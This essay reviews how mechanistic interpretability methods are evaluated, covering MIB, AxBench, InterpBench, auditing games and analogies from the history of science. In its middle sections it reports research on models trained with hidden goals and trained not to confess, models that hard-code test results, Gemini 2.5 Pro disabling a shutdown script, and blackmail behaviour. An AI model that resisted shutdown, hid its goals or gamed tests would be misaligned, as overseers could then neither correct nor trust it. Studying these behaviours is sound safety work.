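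More strikingly, the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than what Mueller and colleagues call neurons, meaning the plain numbers that make up a layer's activity. (Arora and colleagues use the word only for neurons in the perceptrons.) On their website, Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent variable in Gemma 2, where autoencoder features did better. They also describe the autoencoders as "high-variance", with scores sometimes close to the best method's and sometimes close to the worst's.

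### AxBench

Three months earlier, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar result with a different test. It used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of autoencoder features for Gemma 2, so the autoencoders had supposedly already found every one. The benchmark tested methods on concept detection and steering. In detection, a method has to recognise from the model's activity whether a text contains the concept. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its reply to an unrelated instruction.

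A language model judged each steered reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is lower when the points are uneven. Points of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. This prevents a method from winning by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

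| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting here means asking a model either to include the concept in its reply or to judge whether a text contains it. Difference in means subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result as the direction for the concept. Both methods did better than the autoencoder features at producing replies with the concept and at detecting it in texts. Even counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, detected the concept better than the features with the published labels.

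The fourth row suggests that the labels account for much of the poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used their training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders often contained a suitable feature, but the labels led to a different one. Steering did not improve, however. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low scores.

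A May 2026 rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), took up this point. It matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. With these labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training that had scored 0.615 on AxBench, though prompting still did better. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the tags are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why features mostly closed the gap with prompting at including the concept. They also found that the judge gave a 0 for the concept to some replies that plainly matched the label.

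Critics of early leaderboards can point out that for more than a year autoencoders scored low partly because of their labels. Supporters can reply that this mistake was fairly easy to find and correct, because Jørgensen and Hansen could change the labels, run the same kind of test and compare the results with published numbers. If every group had steered its own favourite concepts and judged the replies itself, the cause of the failure would have been much harder to identify.

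### Known variables and unknown ones

The builders' best evidence is that sparse autoencoders, then among the field's most popular instruments, did no better in two separate tests than alternatives that required very little compute. The tests are not wholly independent, since Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang worked on both. Case studies had shown that autoencoders can find features that people consider meaningful, but not that the same researchers would have done worse without them. Showing that requires running an alternative on the same problem, no matter how many meaningful features the autoencoders find.

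Critics can answer that the tests leave out what autoencoders are for, which is finding features that nobody had in mind. Mueller and colleagues concede in an appendix that their test presumes that the variable exists in the model. DAS can look for the position of the right answer only after somebody has thought of that variable and written pairs of prompts that vary it. Nobody could have used DAS to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes without first suspecting that it does. An autoencoder needs no such suspicion, because it learns its features before researchers decide what to look for. Wu and colleagues likewise concede that the supervised methods in AxBench need to know the concepts beforehand. When DAS beats an autoencoder, then, the test's designers have already done the hardest part of the autoencoder's job by identifying the variable.

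This is a good reply to the comparison with DAS, but a weaker one to the comparison with plain numbers. Nobody designed the plain numbers to be meaningful, whereas an autoencoder is meant to divide the activity into better units. If it succeeds, its features should make a known variable easier to isolate, whoever thought of it. A critic would have to claim that autoencoders are bad at isolating known variables but good at isolating unknown ones. That is possible, since the known variables may be unrepresentative, but the critic would need to argue for it.

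People also usually learn to trust an instrument on unfamiliar things by testing it on familiar ones. The Venetian senators who looked through Galileo's telescope could check what they saw by waiting for the distant ships to reach port. But accuracy on ships was only indirect evidence that the telescope would show moons accurately, and neither MIB nor AxBench measures how often a method leads someone to a mechanism they had not thought of.

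### A living benchmark

Mueller and colleagues answer the charge that MIB freezes the field's guesses by saying it should be a "living benchmark" that changes with the field. In August 2025 the maintainers of mib-bench's *leaderboard* were still correcting its code, including variable names in two of the tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used MIB, said in November that both tracks would stay open to new entries. Papers from 2026 still cite the 2025 version.

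Some researchers use the benchmark much as its builders hoped. Arora and colleagues ran RelP, their method of scoring connections, on the circuit track, where it had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tests and the second best on the other two. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while they ran the averaged-gradient method with ten. Readers can tell from this that RelP is an improvement at scoring connections, and roughly by what standard.

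*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like MIB score how well methods locate a circuit, while hardly any test explanations of what its parts do. In the Dallas example, a method could find the right components without explaining that they stand for Texas. The original complaint also persists. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit, researchers who want to compare methods on their own task still have to combine several codebases, and the evaluation criteria have multiplied along with the methods.

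*CircuitKIT* also notes that circuit research has mostly stayed with the same few tasks partly because well-formed pairs of prompts are hard to construct. The toolkit uses templates to build these pairs from ordinary question sets, which should make it easier to add tasks to a suite like MIB. Researchers still have to decide which detail of the prompt to vary, which requires at least a rough idea of what the model might be computing.

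## Positions between the two: practical tasks, known-answer models and certification

Researchers can test interpretability without specifying what a model computes. They can check whether people who say they understand the model can use that understanding, for example to stop a harmful behaviour or predict when it will occur. Neel Nanda and colleagues built a research strategy on this idea in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because they were disappointed by the results, and had moved to problems they think matter for the safety of very capable AI.

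In their scheme, a project has a "North Star", an aim that would really help if achieved, such as detecting hidden goals in future AI systems. Because nobody can study future systems yet, the project also needs a "proxy task" on a present-day model, such as finding a goal deliberately trained into it. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star.

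The Google DeepMind team's main cautionary example is its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features, much as Anthropic did when the tanh penalty misled it. The team found designs that scored better, but after six months it felt it had learned little about whether autoencoders would make models understandable, because nobody could say what a smaller but still substantial error meant. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Olah and Jermyn responded to a misleading metric by looking at the features, whereas the Google DeepMind team looked for a task whose result would be meaningful in itself.

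### When exploration has to face a task

Researchers may explore before they have a task. The Google DeepMind team advises them to pick a setting where useful things are likely to turn up, such as real cases of deception by a deployed model, and to follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which for the team is ideally two weeks. Then they should look for a task on which their insight makes a difference. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, but the prediction should involve something beyond interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a steering vector changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature looks meaningful. Researchers who find no task can give themselves one more fixed period, after which they should move on.

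A project the team supervised began as a study of why models make up facts. The researchers found autoencoder features that seemed to be active when the model had information about the person or thing named in the prompt. Manipulating these features could make the model invent answers instead of saying it didn't know, or refuse to answer simple questions. Nobody had planned to look for these features, so nobody could have written this test beforehand. The discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes would pass the same kind of test.

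This position accepts much of the numbered objection to early leaderboards, including that researchers often don't know what they are looking for (step 2) and that a score can improve while the thing that matters does not (step 4). Choosing the task late also avoids having to define success in advance, as a fixed suite must (step 1). The position disputes step 7, the claim that moving effort away from unscored work does more harm than good. The Google DeepMind team expects curiosity-driven work to be over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so it thinks moving some effort away would be an improvement. The team gives no figures for this and says its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs.

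Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic does similar work, told the Google DeepMind team that he finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Only then could they test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might well have ended the project. The Google DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good taste and early access to new models, and that most of its readers can't count on either. That seems fair, but it means the time limit is there to prevent wasted months and doesn't describe how discoveries happen.

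In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a good argument against demanding a North Star, but a weaker one against proxy tasks, because Newton's mechanics made many predictions that people could check. Another reader cited Kuhn in favour of the tasks, since a paradigm wins by solving problems that its practitioners consider acute. But Kuhn was describing problems that a group already agrees are acute, and interpretability researchers still disagree about which problems are.

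### Will usefulness swallow understanding?

Yogesh worries that usefulness will crowd out understanding, and points to natural-language autoencoders as an example. These are models trained to describe another model's activity in ordinary words. They may help with a safety task, but nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description, and the description can include thoughts that the activity doesn't contain. A team that judged such a tool only by the task might adopt it without learning how the model being described works.

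In partial reply, the pragmatic post says that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers try to discover a model's hidden goal. It also distinguishes contributions to method, which have to be shown to beat simpler methods (the competition Yogesh fears), from contributions to understanding. Researchers who propose an explanation mainly have to show that a surprising prediction derived from it comes true, whether or not another method would have found the explanation sooner.

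That would answer the complaint if most projects fell under the second heading. But the Google DeepMind team thinks most safety-relevant contributions are about method, because today's models are too unlike future ones for facts about them to matter much. It also tells researchers to try the simplest method first and to stop if it works. When the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, it read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. A clearer instruction always fixed the behaviour, so the team never looked inside the model. This was a sensible way to find out why the model misbehaved, but the researchers learned nothing about the mechanism. A field that usually worked this way would learn about mechanisms mainly when simpler methods failed.

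Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding as the goal four days later, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares it to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements and guessing. Someone who knows why a safety technique works also has a better idea of when it will stop working. Gao doesn't reject measurement, and in fact wants more demanding measures. One is to replace a feature's activity with the activity that its written explanation predicts, then see whether the model gets worse. According to Gao, the strongest measures anyone has thought of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them as they improve. (A leaderboard based on the strongest would be a tie for last place.)

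The evidence of progress is that a 2022 circuit for indirect object identification needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, whereas Gao's group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao accepts step 4 and expects researchers to find flaws in every measure, but regards this as normal in a healthy field and no reason to wait. The proposed measures assume that a good explanation consists of features and circuits, the assumption at issue in step 2. A commenter objected to the goal itself, arguing that no human can hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that anyone who settles for answers that are merely much more reliable has adopted something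 like the pragmatic position.

### Models built around a known mechanism

Gao's measures and MIB's are both limited because nobody knows the true mechanism of a natural model. One way around this is to build a model around a mechanism chosen in advance. The tool Tracr does this by translating short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so these models look very unlike trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural transformers to follow such programs. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

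The starting point was a method that trains a transformer with interchange interventions. The experimenters assign each step of a program to a component of the transformer. They then replace the values of a step and its component with the values each takes on a different input, and training penalises the transformer whenever its answer differs from the program's.

This leaves a loophole, since training never swaps the components outside the circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. A transformer could do the calculation in the right component while one outside component adds x and another subtracts it. These two cancel out, so the answer stays correct under every swap inside the circuit, even though swapping either outside component alone would change it. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the outside components and penalising any change in the answer. They trained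 their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

Earlier tests on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. On the 16 models with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The basic form of edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that averages several gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

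But Gupta and colleagues also noticed very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to perfection. Subnetwork probing and basic attribution patching rely on gradients, so their low scores may partly reflect how the models were made. This also weakens the suggestion that the collection is a worst-case test, in which a method that fails on these small models will fail on large ones. A method could fail here because of a peculiarity that large models don't share.

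Anyone who builds an interpretability benchmark faces a dilemma. If you train a model in a realistic way, you can't be sure it learned the mechanism you expected. Forcing it to learn a particular mechanism gives you a known answer, but both the mechanism and the training may be unlike anything in ordinary models. Image recognition benchmarks don't have this problem, because people can look at the photographs and write down what is in them. Known-answer models can still be useful, but a higher score on them is only one piece of evidence, and researchers need controls and other checks before they conclude that a method has improved.

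### Searching for planted behaviour

Auditing games plant a behaviour instead of a whole mechanism. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025, with a model trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from the systems that rate its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the goal found it. The Google DeepMind team praises the game but points out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

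A human team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and made 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from transcripts showing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with a stricter method that also penalised confessions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

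The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped in some cases and hurt in others. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had chat plus one of five such tools.

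| How the model learned its behaviour | Evasive examples only | Confessions penalised too |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From transcripts showing it | +0.9 | −3.8 |

Someone who tested only the models in the top left cell would have concluded that looking inside a model helps. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues warn against relying on one training method, and say that nobody knows which method best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future models.

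Their failures also support part of the case for exploration. In models that cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among many. Olah and Jermyn make a similar argument from the example of the sun.

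Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues examined 33 models that had been given narrow extra training. They could tell what the training had been about by comparing each model's activations with those of the original, even on seemingly unrelated text. They consider these traces artificially strong and advise mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

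Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They used seven training methods to give models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models in each comparison showed the quirk about equally often. How easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended strongly on the method. The quirk was often harder to find in models that learned it from altered data during a normal stage of training, which is more realistic, than in models that learned it afterwards. The differences between methods also varied with the quirk, tool and base model, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for them. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

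Supporters of known-answer models accept that nobody can yet specify what a method should find in a natural model (step 2), and that measures such as faithfulness can fail to show whether an explanation is true (step 4). They disagree with the objection at step 5, because they don't think interventions on natural models are enough to show that a method can be trusted. InterpBench assumes particular units of explanation, since it scores methods by whether they identify the right attention heads and perceptrons. Auditing games avoid this assumption by fixing what there is to discover while letting investigators use any units they like, or none.

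### Testing explanations of unplanted behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a way to score explanations without planting a behaviour in the model. Their software looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users, then edits the prompts to find which changes remove it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 replies when its inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed them "a" and "b". The mechanism is unknown, but researchers can measure the effect of the edit, which gives the test a right answer while keeping the model's training realistic.

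They gave an AI agent the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders or activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activity. Karvonen had helped to invent activation oracles, and all three tools had done well in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions. The result held with agents from three companies, and after another AI spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

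This is a warning against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The comparison is imperfect, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a secret. Karvonen and colleagues also had to forbid interventions, since an agent that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore leaves out what many researchers consider the strongest tool in interpretability. It also scores explanations in terms of the prompt, not the network's internal parts. It is nearly the same as one of the proxy tasks the Google DeepMind team had suggested, predicting which changes to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour.

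### Auditing one study at a time

All of these tests evaluate methods or investigators, but a hospital that wants to rely on a published explanation of its own model needs to know whether that explanation is right. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that such users currently can't find out, because the field has no standard way to check a study after publication. To provide the reliability that certification would bring, they propose a public platform rather than a certifying body. Researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a single chart there at any time. Recurring lessons would become guidelines that users could debate and revise, somewhat like Wikipedia articles, and professional auditors could then apply them to individual studies. Software would record which claims depend on which assumptions, and warn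 people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails.

In an imaginary example of such an audit, researchers study a model that labels descriptions of patients as urgent or not, and claim to have found the components that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors define the behaviour exactly and collect the model, code, data and random seeds. They read the original prompts and the altered versions, in which other symptoms replace those of a heart attack, and confirm that the alterations make the model worse at its task but keep the text natural. The study still holds up when they retrace the search from whole layers down to single components, rerun the baselines, and reproduce the main charts with new prompts.

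The auditors then check the researchers' metric, which counted a component as important if restoring its activity raised the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a restoration raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4, while irrelevant words become less likely. The component helps by the researchers' metric. The auditors instead use the difference between the two labels' scores before the model converts them to probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. This difference falls from ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 to ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.29, so the component pushes the model towards the wrong label. These figures are invented, but Lan and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal. The auditors reject the main claim and ask for a new study with a better metric.

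Lan and colleagues do not think it is too early for standards, although they accept that good practice in interpretability is still unclear and think the field was right to start without fixed rules. They think early drafts would expose disagreements, and that the field would be much harder to organise once it had grown large and varied. As in step 5, they accept interventions as evidence, but they want people other than the original researchers to check them. Step 6, that rankings draw effort towards whatever they score, hardly applies because the platform would not aim to score papers.

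Lan and colleagues go further in some of their sample guidelines than this modest plan suggests. They would have researchers test methods on suites such as MIB and InterpBench. They also treat it as a warning sign when a paper omits community benchmarks or offers purely qualitative pictures without an attempt at falsification, while Olah and Jermyn think that a striking enough pattern can establish that something exists. If journals required papers to follow guidelines like these, they could shut out an unexpected finding, much as a rule about beating the best score would. Lan and colleagues say that their guidelines should be minimal and should never serve as a checklist of correctness. It is hard to predict whether a community would keep to that, and their platform has no users yet.

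## Does interpretability stand where early biology stood?

Lan and colleagues want to start drafting standards before anyone agrees on good practice. Whether that is premature depends partly on how young interpretability is. In 2020 Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of their own field, and compared neural networks seen through new tools with life seen through the first microscopes. The comparison includes both a label, "pre-paradigmatic", and a historical lesson about what such a field needs. The lesson could be right even if the label is wrong, so it makes sense to test them separately.

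### A borrowed paradigm

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older programme that models thinking with networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread across many neurons, and that several representations can overlap in the same neurons.

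Interpretability's methods are also old. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied single neurons in a cat's visual cortex by looking for the stimuli that excited them most, much as interpretability researchers collect the texts that most activate a feature. Neuroscientists were cooling, burning and stimulating parts of brains long before interpretability researchers swapped a model's "Texas" features for "California" ones. Sharkey sees the same continuity in what counts as a contribution. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

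This last parallel makes it harder to use Sharkey's argument in favour of leaderboards. If the field inherited a standard, it was the case study rather than a score. In a case study, someone shows that a particular neuron does something interesting.

Within the borrowed paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so it was enough to find and document some. Researchers in this wave struggled to explain neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists had known of similar neurons for years, under the name "mixed selectivity", so here the field suffered from borrowing too little. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers then adopted sparse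 autoencoders, whose basic idea also came from neuroscience.

Sharkey thinks the second wave has been in crisis since 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A larger autoencoder finds features that a smaller one misses, but it also splits some features into narrower ones, so researchers can't say at any size that they have the right list. Results on practical tasks were mixed, and Google DeepMind's disappointing ones seemed to Sharkey to be the final trigger for the crisis.

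One possible successor, which Sharkey's team works on, is parameter decomposition. It divides a network's weights, instead of its activity, into parts that add up to the original weights. The parts should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. For example, if one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't change the network's answers about anything else. Sharkey says this is promising in theory but not yet a third wave, because current versions aren't robust enough and can't handle large models.

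### Does the label matter?

In the comments, Adam Shai agreed that nobody has the right framework for studying brains. He saw some weak evidence for this in neural networks, where experiments and analyses are easy but ideas borrowed from neuroscience have still had limited success. He also doubted that splitting up weights was so different from splitting up activity. A reader with a background in neuroscience questioned whether the borrowed ideas were neuroscientific in origin, arguing that many date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence overlapped heavily, and that almost every science turns things up or down to see what happens.

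Shai then asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey replied that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic might not matter much for what anyone does. The answer also depends on which parent field you choose. Interpretability has a paradigm if you treat it as a branch of computational neuroscience, but it might well be pre-paradigmatic if you treat it as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for acceptance. Sharkey considers both views legitimate.

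Another reader still wanted a word for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Tan answered that you can say the field "lacks good paradigms". Tan had already argued this at length, judging each candidate paradigm on whether it is true, general and easy to build on. Tan rated a mathematical description of the transformer highest, with nearly full marks on all three, but still found it insufficient. Tan compared it to a complete account of an organism's chemistry, from which you would learn very little about whether the organism has goals.

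I don't think the case against early leaderboards needs the label "pre-paradigmatic". Olah and colleagues describe "extraordinary science" as the condition of a community without a paradigm, whether it never had one or a crisis has weakened the one it had. In both situations researchers don't know the right units of explanation, which is all step 2 of the objection amounts to. A crisis might even make a fixed suite more harmful, since the suite would probably use the units in doubt. Entrants to MIB's variable track, for instance, have to submit a location in the model's activity, so somebody who thinks the basic units lie in the weights has nothing obvious to submit.

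But a field in crisis has a list of specific failures, which a new field lacks. Researchers discovered by comparing numbers that autoencoders understate strong features, and they could do so only because they had a fairly exact idea of what the numbers should be. Tests built on the old units are good for extending that list, but they become a problem when people use them to judge a replacement.

### What happened after Hooke

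Robert Hooke published drawings of cork seen under a microscope in *Micrographia* in 1665. According to Olah and colleagues, microscopes had languished as scientific instruments for around fifty years before that. They take comfort that the discovery of cells was qualitative and still changed the world.

Hooke thought the little boxes he saw in cork were channels for the plant's juices, and another 174 years passed before Theodor Schwann declared that all living things are made of cells. Hooke also counted about 60 of them in an eighteenth of an inch, which makes 1,080 to the inch and 1,259,712,000 to the cubic inch. It is true that once you recognise cells you can count them, but counting them didn't require understanding what they were, and it brought nobody closer to understanding it. This should discourage both people who expect early measurement to produce concepts and people who think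 a striking picture is enough.

Before Schwann, microscopists also had something close to a benchmark. Early in the nineteenth century, several of them reported that animal tissues consisted of tiny globules. In 1827 Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister examined the same kinds of tissue with better lenses and found no such globules. Poor optics had produced most of the globules seen earlier. In the same decade the English microscopist C. R. Goring promoted the use of "test objects", such as the scales of butterfly wings, whose fine markings only a good microscope could show. From the 1840s the instrument maker Friedrich Nobert sold glass plates with bands of finer and finer lines, and microscopists competed to make out the finest.

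This was a ranking of instruments on a fixed set of tasks. It doesn't seem to have held back the study of cells, and it gave people a reason to trust one microscope over another. But it came more than 150 years after Hooke, and it tested only whether an instrument could show fine detail, which everybody wanted whatever they believed about living things. The test didn't depend on any guess about what that detail would turn out to be.

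Olah and colleagues quote three claims from Schwann's 1839 theory, and biologists still accept two of them: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a separate entity and a building block. The third claim, that cells form freely, somewhat as crystals do, was wrong. In the 1840s and 1850s Robert Remak studied developing animal embryos and saw new cells form when existing ones divided. In 1855 Rudolf Virchow popularised the rule that every cell comes from a cell.

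Olah and colleagues conclude that bold claims are worth stating even if some turn out false. That seems right, and in this case further observation corrected the error without a benchmark. But if Schwann's admirers had written a benchmark suite in 1840 to find the best method of studying how cells form, they would probably have rewarded methods for detecting cells as they crystallised out of a fluid. Remak's evidence of cell division would have looked like a failure at the task.

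### The case of the mesosome

Research on bacteria offers a less encouraging example for supporters of qualitative work. From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw intricate folds in the membranes of bacteria, which they later named mesosomes. They found mesosomes in many species and proposed several functions for them, including building the cell wall and separating copies of the DNA. In the 1970s, researchers began to freeze bacteria very quickly instead of treating them with chemicals first. The large folds mostly disappeared, and biologists concluded that the chemical treatment had produced them.

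Mesosomes were intricate enough to look like what Olah and Jermyn call a signal of structure. Biologists took about two decades to find out that sample preparation had produced the structure, because laboratories using similar methods kept confirming one another's results. Interpretability could have the same problem, because most attribution graphs depend on the same kind of replacement model.

Whether a benchmark would have caught the mistake depends on what it measured. One that scored methods by how clearly they showed mesosomes would have favoured the preparation that created them. Researchers found the mistake by giving the same bacteria two different treatments and asking why the pictures differed. This comparison was necessary to settle the question, and they could make it without knowing the right answer beforehand.

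### Experimenting without a theory

Historians of science call the sort of work that Olah and Jermyn defend "exploratory experimentation", which Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian wrote about separately in 1997. Steinle, in *Entering New Fields*, describes it as work that isn't driven by a specific theory, typical of periods when people have no theory or even no suitable concepts. Burian's example was the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet, who used stains to see where cells keep their nucleic acids. Brachet could check a stain by first treating the tissue with an enzyme that destroys RNA. If the colour then did not appear, RNA had been responsible for it. This check is similar to suppressing a feature in a model and seeing what the model stops doing.

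Steinle's best-known case comes from electricity. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that a wire carrying a current deflects a compass needle. The needle turned across the wire instead of towards it, and physicists, who were used to pushes and pulls along straight lines, had no good way to describe that. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday both varied their experimental setups to find out which conditions mattered. According to a description of Steinle's book on the two men, this phase produced decisive conceptual innovations, but they ended up with incompatible theories, Ampère's of forces acting at a distance and Faraday's leading to fields.

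Exploration produced new concepts here without any shared suite. It did not produce agreement, and for a long time it didn't need to, since both lines of work contributed to the same technology. But the case is less like interpretability than it looks, because Ampère could draw on a century of research on electricity and a well-developed mathematical physics. He was exploring a new area of a mature science, as scientists in mature fields often do.

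Steinle (2002) opens *Challenging Established Concepts* with a passage that describes what each side fears. According to the passage, experiments in a new field are poorly defined. As the field develops, they become better defined but stop being independent, because a system of earlier experiments and decisions shapes them. A benchmark speeds up both processes by giving everyone a well-defined experiment that includes the decisions of the people who wrote it.

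### Kuhn on measurement

In *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961), Kuhn wanted every science to become quantitative but denied that this goal could be "effectively sought by measuring". He argued that scientists often can't get useful numbers until they know from theory which numbers to look for, and wrote that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction".

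His main example is John Dalton's atomic theory, which *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) goes through in detail. Before Dalton, chemists' figures for the weights in which substances combine were complicated and inconsistent. The theory gave them results to aim for, and they adjusted their instruments and techniques accordingly. Part of the earlier trouble was the way chemists expressed the weights. One oxide of carbon is about 57% oxygen by weight and the other about 73%, and these percentages show no obvious pattern. But per gram of carbon, the first contains about 1.33 grams of oxygen and the second about 2.67 grams. The second amount is twice the first, as you'd expect if the second oxide has two atoms of oxygen for every one in the first.

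This supports step 2 of the objection well. Chemists could have ranked methods by how precisely they measured the percentages, and the winning method would have brought them no closer to atomic theory. Kuhn also remarked that physical science has self-fulfilling prophecies. When everyone adjusts their technique until the numbers agree with the theory, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, finding an expected circuit would be weaker evidence if someone had tuned the method until it found that circuit.

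Kuhn's claim has exceptions, and spectral lines are one. These are the narrow bands of colour, or gaps between them, that appear when a prism or grating spreads light out. Olah and Jermyn cite them as a qualitative discovery that "only really became quantitative" with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which dates from 1913. That gets the order wrong. Joseph von Fraunhofer mapped more than 500 dark lines in sunlight about a century earlier, and in 1868 Anders Ångström published a table of wavelengths that other researchers adopted as a standard. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for hydrogen's visible lines:

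λ = 364.56 · n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

With n = 3 it gives 656.2, and with n = 4 it gives 486.1, as Ångström had measured. Balmer had no idea why the formula worked. Bohr later used it as a clue to the structure of the atom. Precise, standardised measurements therefore came first, then a law, and the theory last. (The lines were at least easy to recognise. Nobody was arguing about whether a line was the right thing to measure, as interpretability researchers still do about features.)

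Thermometers are a second exception. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that Galileo and Fahrenheit measured temperature well before anyone understood the conservation of energy, though it cautions that marking a scale on a thermometer already relies on some ideas about heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early users faced. Checking whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the real temperature, which requires a thermometer you can trust.

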